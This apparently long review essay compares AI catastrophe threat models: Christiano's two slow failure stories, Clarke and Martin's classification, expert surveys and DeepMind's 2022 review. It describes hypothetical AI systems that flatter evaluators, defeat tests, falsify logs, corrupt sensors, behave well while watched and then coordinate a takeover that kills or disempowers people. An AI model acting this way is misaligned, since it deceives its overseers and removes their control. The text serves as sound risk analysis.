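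Christiano expected the gap between training feedback and later checks to be much smaller than the gap between everything people can check and what they really want. He thought developers would look for training methods that produce systems able to pass the later checks, and he considered ten thousand historical examples of one-year plans a realistic dataset. He also argued that a method that works for tasks lasting from one second to one month, which is more than two million seconds, has already covered about six powers of ten. Going from one month to two years adds only a little more than one.

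Christiano imagined that developers train a system on human evaluations after one week and check it with evaluations after one year, although people really care about how things will look after a hundred years. He said even this was much better than the actual situation, but he would still give a significant probability to systems that pass at one year and fail later. Ngo thought that a system used mainly for individual tasks would have to be quite badly misaligned before it carried out a systematic plan to deceive people. If a system did behave well for a year, he thought that either its developers had found a sound training method or it was deliberately deceiving them, which is the possibility described in Part II.

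Ngo and Christiano moved closer but did not fully agree. Ngo said he was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it. Christiano agreed that everything depended on how training generalizes, which his essay had hardly explored. He often argued to pessimists that people who really tried would have at least a 25 or 50 per cent chance of getting systems that generalize as intended, and to optimists that the chance was at most 50 or 75 per cent. If they failed, he thought systems would probably end up maximizing their reward, pursuing some arbitrary goal, or doing something in between. Which of these happened did not matter much to him, because they all seemed bad and people could avert them in the same way. That probably explains why he never separated the two stories as sharply as people who later classified them wanted to.

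One participant in the discussion accepted both kinds of bad generalization but did not see why the whimper should end in catastrophe, since people could keep working on alignment and replace the faulty systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they might keep working and keep failing. Even a billion dollars a year could mostly pay for irrelevant research, and serious investment might begin only five or ten years before the singularity. When people finally tried to replace the systems, they might fail visibly, or everything might look fine because they could no longer perceive or affect the real world. The slow story might therefore end abruptly, unless people were too disorganized to put up a fight.

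A later commenter on another post argued that the threat in Part I depends on power-seeking. Social media companies can change systems already in use, as YouTube did when it altered a recommendation algorithm that originally maximized clicks. The commenter doubted that any of the five lock-in mechanisms Clarke had listed could make misaligned AI permanent unless the AI itself resisted change. Christiano largely agreed. In a reply that a reader named Mau copied into the comments on *What failure looks like*, he wrote that he counted catastrophic versions of Part I as a subset or framing of "misaligned power-seeking", which he saw as the main way the problem would become locked in. To a lesser extent, proxies might also prevent people from using AI to improve things like governance. He called this a missed opportunity, comparable to the failures of the education system, and did not consider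 it an existential risk in itself.

This reply brings Part I much closer to Part II than his 2019 answer to Maxwell did. The two remarks are compatible, since he had told Maxwell only what he was *mostly* worried about. But a system that defends its position so it can keep raising a measured score is seeking influence to serve a goal that someone specified, and in 2019 he had played down that route to influence-seeking.

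### A second version of the slow story

In April 2021 Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which imagines how things end when AI systems pursue measurable results. He had written it some months earlier and posted it after the AI researcher Andrew Critch published a similar story. In it, AI takes over running factories, shipping and investment, and designs both weapons and newer AI. People can no longer judge a factory design or a military plan on its merits, so they judge by results. They know that their investments make money, their cities survive in war games, and consumers like the products.

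At first the systems cheat in ways that people discover. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones corrupt the communications that would have revealed the loss of a city, then let the enemy take it. Developers respond to each failure with a sensible remedy. They penalize gains that later turn out to be fraudulent, replace audit figures with corrected ones, and add satellites and other sensors so that if someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others will record it.

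These repairs work for a long time. The systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious now or a year later. When nobody can trace attacks by hostile drones, regulators create new surveillance and accounting rules that make the attacks traceable. People are safe again, although they do not understand how the rules work. Their lives improve by every measure they have. They could still shut the machinery down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

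Eventually machines have built the sensors, communications and accountability systems, whose only real purpose is to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem. People train watchdog systems to warn them of trouble, but these can always produce a frightening story, so people can't tell real warnings from false ones. An inspector who takes a factory apart finds robots and components whose purpose she can't work out. She can learn whether the factory makes consumer goods or weapons only by asking another AI system.

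Then the checks fail completely, and the failure does not appear in any report. Machines insert security flaws into sensors or destroy the sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news for ever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano wrote that everything is now perfect from the machines' perspective, while humans are "either dead or totally disempowered".

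The systems in this story generalize "correctly", in that they keep trying to make things look good to an enhanced version of human judgment rather than acquiring some unrelated goal. Christiano also sketched variants. A system might care only about the figures that reach its own copy, so it would need to seize only the hardware it runs on. Or it might have an arbitrary goal and behave well in training to gain power later, as in Part II. It would then only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controls, without corrupting any sensors. He expected these variants to lead to fairly similar stories, usually with an earlier failure. Extra sensors would do much less to prevent that failure, but the variants might leave more technical ways out.

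The story depends on many separate systems turning on people together, but it barely explains why they would. Christiano (2023) gave a fuller account in a talk two years later, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Each system would gain from joining a takeover only if enough others joined, as in a human revolt or coup. While people seem to be in control, every system behaves well because the others would stop it if it didn't. A war could weaken that control. A few systems might then misbehave, and their success would show the rest that it was time to join. This could happen whether the systems want a high reward or have some arbitrary goal. He thought the two failures were connected and together made a takeover more plausible than either would alone. He put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of per cent.

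Christiano also explained in the talk why punishing small offences might not help. An AI system that seeks a high reward might begin by flattering its evaluators, then write code that defeats their tests, falsify logs, and take over a server to hide its errors. When people catch it and lower its reward, it may learn to stop cheating. It may equally learn to cheat only when nobody will ever be able to lower its reward, which a takeover would guarantee. He could not say which it would learn.

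The ending of the 2021 story is hard to reconcile with what Christiano had told Shulman two years earlier, that inner misalignment was the only reason to worry about an AI killing everyone. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem, but the systems still kill people to protect the reports they were trained to keep favourable. His view of what a faulty objective could do by itself had changed more than his forecast had. In 2019 he already expected defences against corrupted sensors to fail eventually, with a takeover soon afterwards. In 2021 he still considered the story unlikely in its details. In the story, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points. He was also sceptical that society would be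 so united, and thought stories in which AI systems openly commit fraud and theft much earlier, and civilization loses the means to correct them, were likelier.

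## Clarke and Martin (2021) classify both stories as misalignment

Christiano did not clearly separate his two stories. In September 2021, Clarke and Martin distinguished them more sharply in a comparison of seven AI takeover scenarios and classified both as misalignment. This classification follows partly from their definition of takeover, which excludes stories without misaligned systems.

Clarke and Martin distinguish the scenarios by speed, number and alignment. Speed is whether AI capabilities jump within a very short time, much faster than past progress would suggest. Number is whether one AI system takes over or many do. Alignment covers what goals the systems pursue and whether the misalignment is outer or inner.

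| Scenario | Speed | Systems that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | fast | one | outer or inner, depending on the version |
| Flash economy | fast | many | outer |
| Part I | slow | many | outer |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | slow | many | outer |
| Production Web | slow | many | outer |
| Part II | slow | many | inner |
| Soft takeoff | slow | one | outer or inner |

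In the brain in a box scenario, a single system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. This is the stereotype that Christiano thought unlikely. In the flash economy, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide industry among themselves. The Production Web is similar to the flash economy but slower. The soft takeoff begins like Christiano's stories, but then one AI acquires more computing hardware, improves itself faster than its rivals and defeats them all.

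Parts I and II differ only in the last column. In Part I, developers train systems on objectives such as reducing reported crime, and the systems acquire goals that match those objectives or extend them naturally. This is outer misalignment because the objectives themselves are flawed. In Part II, the systems learn an unrelated goal that training happens to produce, such as avoiding being shut down, and seek influence to achieve it. This is inner misalignment, which could occur even if the training objective captured exactly what people wanted.

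Clarke and Martin assume highly agentic, generally capable systems in all seven scenarios, and they explicitly include Part I. These systems have large-scale objectives in the physical world and can carry out long-term plans on their own. Clarke and Martin found it hard to imagine non-agentic systems taking control of the future, because such systems are by definition worse than people at planning for it. They left open whether non-agentic systems could cause an existential catastrophe in some other way. If Part I were about simple tools, as Ngo first read it, it would fall outside their scheme.

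### The sensory window

The three variables do not separate Part I from the two other slow scenarios with outer misalignment. Clarke and Martin therefore treat outer alignment as a matter of degree. Their scale runs from an objective that captures nothing people value, such as maximizing the number of paperclips, to one that rewards a system to the extent that it really tries to help its operator.

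Clarke and Martin describe the feedback used in training as a "sensory window" through which the system views the world. It resembles a huge set of camera feeds, combined with human ratings and figures such as GDP, unemployment and approval ratings. Training selects systems that make the view through this window look good. A powerful enough system can do that by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors. The more the window covers, the more a system has to fake, and the longer life keeps looking good to the people living it.

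In the invented city, policies were judged by the yearly total of reported crimes, so a policy could score well by frightening victims out of reporting. If policies were also judged by hospital records, street cameras and a survey of residents, a policy would have to prevent more crime or falsify all four sources to score well.

Clarke and Martin place Part I at the end of the range with the richest window. The window in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* is smaller, and machines eventually seize the sensors. In the Production Web, the window contains little beyond a crude measure such as productive output, and it doesn't include anyone's approval. The systems in Part II don't need to keep anything looking good and only have to stop people from taking back control. As the window shrinks, the point of no return comes sooner, because taking control openly requires less sophistication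 than taking it unnoticed. Early accidents also become more frequent or severe, because training penalizes fewer of them.

For Part I, Clarke and Martin roughly guessed, without calculating it, that there was a decent chance, "maybe 50:50", that the systems would leave some humans alone, though mostly without power. They reasoned that it would be too hard for the systems to cause extinction without the deaths showing up on their sensors and metrics. Their reasoning fits Christiano's remark to Shulman that human reviewers would notice robots killing people, but it fits less well with his admission in the same exchange that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year.

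Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's 2020 analysis, was more pessimistic about the long run. He argued that most easily measured goals, if a system pursues them hard enough, lead to a world with no place for people, though people might survive for decades first. A law-enforcement AI might begin with education programmes and cuts in lead pollution, but he saw no sharp line between these and rewiring human brains so that everyone obeys the law.

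The ordering also depends on how one reads Christiano. The proxies in his 2019 essay are mostly single figures, such as reported crime or the number of complaints, whereas people in his 2021 story add satellites and hundreds of cameras. A reader going by these details alone could reverse the order.

### Why people deploy the systems and cannot withdraw them

In Part I, some people warn that the systems will do long-term harm, but institutions deploy them anyway. Clarke and Martin thought competitive pressure was probably necessary to explain this. A fast scenario needs less explanation because the takeover follows deployment too quickly for anyone to react, whereas a slow one requires many organizations to keep making the same mistake for years.

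Their follow-up on the assumptions behind each scenario identifies three decisions that Part I requires: to develop the technology, to automate on a large scale, and to respond inadequately to warning signs. The systems need almost no ability to seize power because people keep delegating power to them.

So Part I has a structural cause, even though Clarke and Martin classify it as misalignment. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, replacing one reckless company with a careful one would change little, because competitors would still deploy the systems. But giving all the systems the goals people actually have would also prevent this version of the story, so the two categories describe different conditions that the catastrophe needs.

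Clarke and Martin first wrote that *Another (outer) alignment failure story* probably needs somewhat more competition than Part I, or faster AI progress, because its more frequent accidents would otherwise prompt people to act. In the follow-up, they wrote instead that it assumes less competition than Part I, because society coordinates better on repairs.

A year earlier, Clarke had also listed competition as the first of five lock-in mechanisms. His example was American police departments' use of predictive software that is biased against people of colour. A department with crime targets and a limited budget does better by using cheap software than by hiring extra staff to check whether it is fair.

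Shah questioned this example, arguing that even someone with complete control and a long view might prefer lower crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm to higher crime and only human bias. Clarke agreed, but added that each such choice may entrench the software or set a precedent, which could do more harm once the systems are more capable.

To judge whether the mechanisms could really lock in a bad outcome, Clarke looked at three historical cases.

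| Case | Mechanisms | What made it hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | competition, lobbying, uncertainty | physical changes to the climate |
| The agricultural revolution | competition, dependence | populations too large for hunting and gathering, and lost skills |
| The colonization of New Zealand | competition, uncertainty, resistance | the colonists' growing power |

The agricultural case depends on the claim that farming made the average life worse for thousands of years, which is based on a disputed reading of ancient skeletons. Farming spread anyway because communities that farmed grew larger and displaced their neighbours.

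The loss of control took about a century in New Zealand, the case Clarke found closest to Part I. In 1769 Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Competition was severe, and the Musket Wars devastated tribes that had no guns. It was also unclear at first that anything was wrong. Most early contact was peaceful, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. A secure foothold was enough to make the British dangerous, even without new goals.

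The British case resembles outer misalignment because the goal stays the same while the behaviour changes as power grows. But the British arrived with their own goals, whereas people in Part I choose what to train their systems on. The case is therefore better evidence that a group can gradually lose control than that badly chosen objectives will cause that loss.

Clarke thought AI could strengthen some of these mechanisms. Misinformation might divide people's attention enough to prevent collective action, even if it convinced nobody. If most people were no longer needed to run the economy, dependence would be deeper than in the agricultural or industrial revolutions. He was less sure about the effect of speed, because harm that appears quickly may alarm people into acting but leaves them less time to do so.

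He also described a case of optimizing a proxy without AI. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and it influences officers' pay and promotion. One year, reported crime in New York was down 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40 per cent. The tampering was eventually discovered, and Clarke feared that similar tampering by machine-learning systems would be harder to detect. Shah replied that such systems are easier to interpret than people. He accepted that a single system that replaced a whole institution might be harder to understand than the institution, but he expected AI to be replacing individual people while failure could still be prevented.

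A year before he and Martin classified Part I as misalignment, Clarke wrote in a footnote that he was worried it could happen even with a satisfactory solution to intent alignment. He left that possibility for another time. Such a case might fall outside their definition of takeover, because an AI system that tries to do what its operator wants need not have a goal that people would reject.

### How likely researchers thought each story was

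In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organizations, which AI catastrophes they considered most likely (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Seventy-five (56 per cent) replied. Earlier surveys had asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe at all, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. This one asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios and of a catch-all for anything else.

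| Scenario | The survey's description, in brief | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world | 16% |
| Part II | Training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence; they fail catastrophically, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future | 16% |
| Part I | AI systems pursue easy-to-measure goals instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future | 18% |
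| War | AI developments worsen a war between humans | 15–18% |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI | 15–18% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The published summary gives only a range for the five means. The separate figures for the first three come from Clarke and Martin, who used a preprint of the full paper. The medians were lower, between 10 and 12.5 per cent for the named scenarios and 20 per cent for the catch-all. All these figures are conditional on AI causing an existential catastrophe. Someone who thought such a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening, and attributed 18 per cent of that to Part I, would put the chance of a Part I catastrophe at 1.8 per cent.

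The survey separated the two stories more sharply than Christiano did. Its description of Part I excluded any case in which Part II or the superintelligence scenario also occurred, so the 18 per cent covers only cases in which neither did. Christiano expected a robot takeover to follow soon if things went as in Part I, so a respondent who agreed with him might have assigned much of the probability of Part I to another option.

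Respondents disagreed a great deal. Every scenario received a probability of at least 70 per cent from someone, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10 per cent each. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6 (complete certainty). Part I's two-point lead over Part II is therefore not very meaningful.

The categories also overlapped. A commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that the question seemed to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI could have prevented if anyone had built one by then. The survey's designers had meant to include such cases but had not said so in the instructions, and one respondent remembered being unsure how to treat them. Another reader tried to compare fields of work by matching each scenario in the results to the research that would prevent it.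 Clarke replied that the scenarios did not match fields one to one, and that better cooperation, for example, could make both misalignment and war less likely.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a larger, more recent study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Even assuming pragmatic mitigations, they gave five risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. These estimates are hard to compare with the earlier figures because they cover how likely a catastrophe is, not which kind it would be if one happened. Part I could also plausibly involve several of these risks at once.

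### Whether outer and inner misalignment can be separated

Clarke and Martin's separation of Part I from Part II is only as firm as the distinction between outer and inner misalignment. They knew researchers disagreed about how to define these terms, and took account of Ngo's argument that it is unclear what a "safe" objective would be.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022) that researchers should mostly drop this way of thinking. He mainly criticized a plan for building safe AI in which developers write an objective that captures what people want, train a system on it, and make the system care about nothing else. Suppose they want diamonds. A system that cares about someone's *estimate* of how many diamonds its plan will produce has a reason to fool the estimator, whereas a system that cares about diamonds does not.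 Turner thought developers should aim for the second kind of system, so they would not need an objective that nothing could fool.

In Turner's view, reward shapes a system as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel does not have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, without valuing that for its own sake. He argued that human values develop similarly. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to maximize the reward signals in his brain, even though past rewards helped form his loyalty.

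If Turner is right about training, Part I becomes harder to classify as purely outer misalignment, because that label requires systems whose goals match the measured objective. A system trained to reduce reported crime might come to care about quiet streets, its own budget and pleasing the mayor, to different degrees. Christiano had likewise told Ngo to expect a mixture. In the AXRP interview, which Turner quotes, Christiano doubted that one could look at a system and say "that part's outer alignment and that part's inner alignment". Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, later wrote that "our biggest mistake" had been to presume that aligned AI would be built by finding an aligned objective and then training a system to optimize it.

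Turner also reports a partial defence from Shah, who compares the idea that training produces reward-maximizers to Newtonian mechanics. It approximates a more accurate account that is harder to reason with, and people who use it should remember where it fails. One reader accepted Turner's description of training but thought it made alignment harder, because developers have even less control over a system's goal if the objective does not determine it. Unintended goals like those in Part II would then be a larger share of the danger.

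Shah objected more strongly to using the terms to sort failures. In *Pop quiz*, he described giving two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most called the first outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment, even though the second was just the first with more information added. While extra information can resolve an ambiguous case, it cannot turn a clear case of outer misalignment into a clear case of inner misalignment. Shah concluded that sorting failures this way was misguided.

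*Outer vs inner misalignment* sorts failures by their main cause. A failure is outer if it comes mainly from incorrect rewards during training, and inner if it comes mainly from inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how a system generalizes from its training. In the city example, policy B is an outer failure because the city rewarded it for frightening victims. Policy C is harder to place because the city rewarded it for the same conduct, but it also acquired a goal of its own.

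The two still need different fixes. If the city had counted actual crimes correctly from the start, B would have lost to A. C would have behaved like A for as long as it needed to, then done whatever kept it in its position. The distinction is therefore worth keeping even if real systems turn out to be mixtures, because better measurement helps with the problem with B but may only conceal the problem with C.

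A commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* attributed much of the confusion to people using the terms in two ways, sometimes for threats and sometimes for goals that a particular kind of safety proposal has to achieve. Turner mainly criticized the second use, while Clarke and Martin relied on the first, so Shah's quiz challenges their scheme more directly than Turner's criticism does. The quiz casts doubt on whether Part I is outer misalignment and Part II is inner, but not on whether both are misalignment, because the definition of takeover requires only that the systems have goals people would reject.

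## DeepMind's 2022 review separates the stories by their route to catastrophe

Clarke and Martin separated the two stories by the kind of misalignment involved. About a year later, in November 2022, DeepMind's AGI safety team published *Threat Model Literature Review*, which covers ten threat models, and a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which explains how the team sorted them. The team considered both the kind of misalignment and how it leads to catastrophe. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means any powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe.

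The team focused on popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, and left out those in which people make poor decisions about how to use AI. Its choice of Part I therefore implies that it saw a technical fault as the main source of risk in that story.

### Technical cause and path

The team sorted the threat models by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The technical cause can be specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. The team counts a failure as specification gaming only if the feedback on the training data was bad. Feedback is good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system remains capable in a new situation.

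These definitions depend on which actions earn a reward, regardless of why the system takes them. If a misaligned system behaves well to hide its intentions and developers reward it, the team still counts that as good feedback. In the invented city, policy B kept reports down by frightening victims, which no well-motivated system would do, so B is specification gaming. Policy C earned the same score in the same way and will later do whatever keeps it in its position, so it involves both causes. If the city had counted actual crimes, C would have behaved like A during training, and goal misgeneralization would be the only cause.

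The team admitted a drawback of its definition, which is that a single badly rewarded example among a huge number makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if that example made no difference. A commenter made the more basic objection that no feedback could be good in every case, because people can only reward what they observe, so any feedback will also reward a system that fakes the observations. Another participant defended the definition, replying that feedback that is good in every case is far too much to ask for, and that the aim should be a reward signal that captures everything the AI system itself knows.

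The path to catastrophe is either misaligned power-seeking or the interaction of multiple systems. In misaligned power-seeking, a system seeks power because power gives it more options for achieving a goal its designers did not intend. In the other path, the risk comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and cannot easily stop or replace. The number of systems does not distinguish the two paths, because the team expected many AI systems to exist in every realistic scenario.

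Besides Christiano's two stories, the review covers eight threat models:

- Joseph Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims, and puts the chance that all six hold by 2070 at about 5 per cent.
- Ajeya Cotra describes one company that trains a model on human feedback and loses control of it.
- Ngo describes how a neural network might acquire misaligned goals as developers scale it up.
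- Shah treats any likely training method as a search through possible programs.
- Nate Soares expects a system's capabilities to advance suddenly and leave alignment methods behind.
- Hubinger argues that training is likely to produce deceptively aligned systems.
- Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would tamper with the source of its reward.
- Critch contributes the Production Web.

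| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen and colleagues | **Part II**, Carlsmith, Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of multiple systems | **Part I**, Critch | none found | none found |

Christiano's stories differ on both counts. Clarke and Martin had attributed Part II to inner misalignment alone. The DeepMind team thought bad feedback also played a substantial part, but it added that all five threat models in that cell would still work if one of the two causes were absent.

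The companion post's table groups the technical causes under "Source of misalignment", so Part I begins with misalignment here too. But only the power-seeking path has "misaligned" in its name. A reader can therefore cite the table to classify Part I as misalignment, based on its cause, or as a multi-agent failure, based on its path. A later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists misalignment and structural risks as separate areas.

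The two paths also overlap more than the table shows. The cascade of failures in Part II is close to the team's description of interacting systems. The team called the two empty cells potential gaps in the literature, but Part II could arguably fill one of them. The team also acknowledged that it had not analysed the multiple-systems path much and that such scenarios could have other technical causes.

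### The team's version of Part I

The placement of Part I depends on how it is read. A note in *Threat Model Literature Review* describes Christiano's essay as "somewhat ambiguous about whether it involves power-seeking behavior". The DeepMind team recognized that his later comments suggested he had imagined power-seeking in this story, but it analysed a version without any because that version differs most from the other threat models and because many people think of the story this way.

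If power-seeking were restored to Part I, its cause would be specification gaming and its path to catastrophe would be power-seeking. Part I would then sit beside the scenario from Cohen and colleagues, in which an agent tampers with the sensor that supplies its reward, much as the machines in Christiano's 2021 story seize the cameras. Only Critch's scenario would remain in the bottom row. The table is therefore good evidence of the way many readers understood Part I, but weak evidence of what Christiano meant.

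The choice also affected the team's assessment, which identified three strengths in Part I. Many machine-learning systems already learn from results that are easy to measure. The story's gradual progress fits the mostly incremental advances of recent years. Similar failures have already occurred elsewhere, as when scientists commit malpractice or social media companies promote outrage.

The team also listed three weaknesses:

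- Without an adversary that seeks power, it is less believable that people could not solve the problems. They might keep finding acceptable proxies because capabilities never jump suddenly.
- AI might improve human reasoning enough to solve the problems by default, even if nobody makes a concerted effort.
- The outcome might be little worse than a familiar society without AI, where shareholders and corrupt officials already pose similar dangers.

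The first weakness follows from the team's decision to leave out power-seeking. This removes the optimizers' resistance to reform, which Shah had considered one of the two main reasons to expect lock-in. Only Clarke's other four mechanisms are left to keep people from repairing the damage. The comparison with corrupt officials is also more reassuring in this version, because systems that do not seek power would not go on to the takeover Christiano expected.

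The team judged each threat model by how well it helped generate and prioritize alignment research, and did not intend these lists as overall verdicts. It explained this in a note added after Cohen objected to some of the weaknesses it had listed for his paper. One was that his argument does not apply to supervised learning, in which a system learns to imitate examples. Cohen replied that this was hardly a weakness if supervised learning was unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. For the team's purpose, a version of Part I that differs from everything else may be useful even if it is less plausible.

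DeepMind's review lists four strengths of Part II. The scenario could plausibly happen with something like scaled-up versions of existing methods, and it could happen by default. Power-seeking may be more likely than the intended behaviour, which is a narrower target. It would also be hard to remove by training, because a power-seeking system might game whatever proxy people used for good behaviour.

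Its weaknesses mostly concern missing detail:

- The story does not specify which systems people automate or how those systems go wrong, so it is hard to judge how likely the cascade of failures is.
- It does not explain why people would fail to regulate important strategic infrastructure, for example by requiring human military decision-makers.
- In 2022 there was little evidence that machine-learning systems developed power-seeking on their own.
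- Deception would score well on many training metrics, but the story does not explain why training would be likely to find a deceptive strategy.

Christiano's essay partly addresses the point about military decision-makers. In it, a human military leader gives an order that has no effect, so a rule keeping people in command would also have to cover the automated systems that carry out their orders.

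### The team's consensus resembles Part II

The team also asked its members to suppose that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it most likely happened. The threat model they agreed on is much closer to Part II than to Part I.

The development model in *Clarifying AI X-risk* involves few fundamental innovations beyond existing methods. Developers scale up large neural networks and refine them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a system's outputs and training reinforces the ones they prefer. Both technical causes contribute to the risk, but goal misgeneralization contributes slightly more.

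In the risk model, training produces what the team called a misaligned consequentialist, a system that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and chooses the one that does best on a metric people didn't intend as its goal. The team thought such a system might arise mainly during RLHF, because RLHF tasks reward planning more than pretraining does. The system seeks power and hides this by behaving well. Important people don't understand the warning signs, and researchers struggle to work out what is happening inside the network.

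The team considered Cotra's threat model the closest to its own. In her scenario, a company racing its competitors takes only basic precautions as it trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many kinds of tasks. Alex becomes a skilled planner with long-term goals, and comes to understand that it is a machine-learning model and how its evaluators think. It behaves well while people are in control. The company then deploys many copies to automate research, people start to lose control, and Alex has reason to seek power.

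Cotra argues that this could happen whether Alex wants a high reward or has acquired some other goal. An Alex that wants a high reward partly resembles the systems in Part I, because it pursues the ratings people gave it in training. The takeover looks like Part II in both cases. This fits Christiano's remark to Ngo that the first story fades into the second.

One later commenter, who used the scheme in talks on alignment, still endorsed both the scheme and the consensus, but was unsure whether large language models would become goal-directed enough for the deceptive part of the story.

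### Whether human feedback makes Part I more likely

One commenter on the companion post was surprised that the team had chosen a scheming consequentialist as the most probable failure, and thought Part I was much more plausible as the default outcome. RLHF already rewards actions that deceive the people giving the feedback, so a system can be deceptive without planning ahead or seeking power. Other things being equal, a story that needs fewer assumptions to reach disaster should be more probable.

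One of the post's authors, speaking personally, replied that people would usually stop a misaligned system that never thought about deceiving them. If it ran in a data centre that people could switch off, it would at some point ask them to help with something they didn't want, and they would refuse and shut it down. The author also expected AI systems clever enough to think about deception to arrive before systems powerful enough to ignore people altogether. The author guessed, at odds of about 20 to 1, that an existential catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Shah similarly believes that if misaligned AI leads to extinction, it will almost certainly do so through deception.

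The author also rejected the argument that a story is better if it makes fewer assumptions. The story with the fewest assumptions is that disaster happens, which doesn't help anyone prevent it. Explicit deception is a useful detail because it implies that the AI system knows its designers did not intend what it is doing. Researchers could then look for ways to extract that knowledge without first specifying all of human values.

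The reader doubted that deception would always leave such a trace. People often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, or unthinkingly behave better when someone is watching. Training that rewards deception could similarly produce habits that mislead people without the system containing any thought of misleading them. The author found this plausible but still hoped that researchers could detect it by analysing the system, because the system would probably compute a reason to prefer the deceptive action somewhere. The reader answered that a good habit of thought can rule out alternatives before they are considered, but both agreed that this was not central to their dispute.

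Another participant asked why deception alone would lead to catastrophe. A language model whose goal was to deceive everyone it talked to would deceive some people, but it would have no plan to take over the world.

The first reader answered that companies will put AI in charge of large parts of the economy because it is profitable. Systems that deceive people in ways that gain power will tend to make more money, whether or not the deception is intentional, so companies will keep and copy those systems. The other participant accepted that specification gaming alone could cause an existential catastrophe under the wrong social conditions.

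This argument gives Part I a source of power-seeking that the DeepMind scheme leaves out. The team defined power-seeking as something a system does to serve its own goal, but here the market selects for it, as it selects for profitable companies. The technical cause is still faulty feedback, but competition now drives much of the power-seeking that the consensus threat model attributes to a scheming system.

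### A critic groups the two stories together

In June 2023 an intern at EffiSciences published *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, which calls the DeepMind classification inadequate because its technical causes need finer distinctions. The clearest example is the scenario in Cohen and colleagues' paper, which the DeepMind team attributed to specification gaming but the intern thought was a better fit for goal misgeneralization.

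Suppose an agent receives a reward for keeping a room at a certain temperature, as measured by a sensor. Its past rewards could equally well have been for the room's temperature or for the sensor's reading. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would test both explanations, find that the reward depends on the reading, and tamper with the sensor.

If the sensor was accurate throughout training, the feedback was good by the team's definition, which supports the intern's classification. Cohen wrote in the comments that his discussion of the two explanations was "fundamentally about goal (mis)generalization".

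The cause of Part I could change in the same way. If every victim reported every crime while the city trained its systems, reports would match crimes and the feedback would be good. If a system then began frightening victims only after the city deployed it, that would be goal misgeneralization. The team's label therefore applies only if the proxy was already rewarding bad behaviour during training.

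The intern also sorted the threat models into three classes. In one, advanced intelligence is dangerous almost regardless of circumstances. In another, the world is already heading towards deceptive, power-seeking AI. The third, "Society matters", includes both of Christiano's stories and two of Critch's. Its scenarios depend on arms races, economic incentives and other social failures that keep people from dealing with the hard parts of alignment.

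The intern warned that this grouping might be the least accurate part of the document. One of the document's conclusions treats Part I as a disaster that could happen even if no AI system were an agent, which is the reading Christiano had rejected. Still, the grouping shows more clearly than the DeepMind table that in both stories people keep deploying systems they have reason to distrust. The intern thought such scenarios looked quite solvable with aligned AGI, but warned that people could learn how to build it and still die because someone did not use the method.

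## Critch and Christiano dispute whether aligned AI would prevent the slow story

The DeepMind team grouped Part I with only one other threat model, Andrew Critch's Production Web. Critch published it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021, a week before Christiano posted his second slow story. A "multipolar" world has several AI-enabled powers instead of one. In each of Critch's stories, humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person or machine is the cause. Christiano replied in the comments that the stories sounded like ordinary misalignment, and the two argued about it at length.

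### The Production Web

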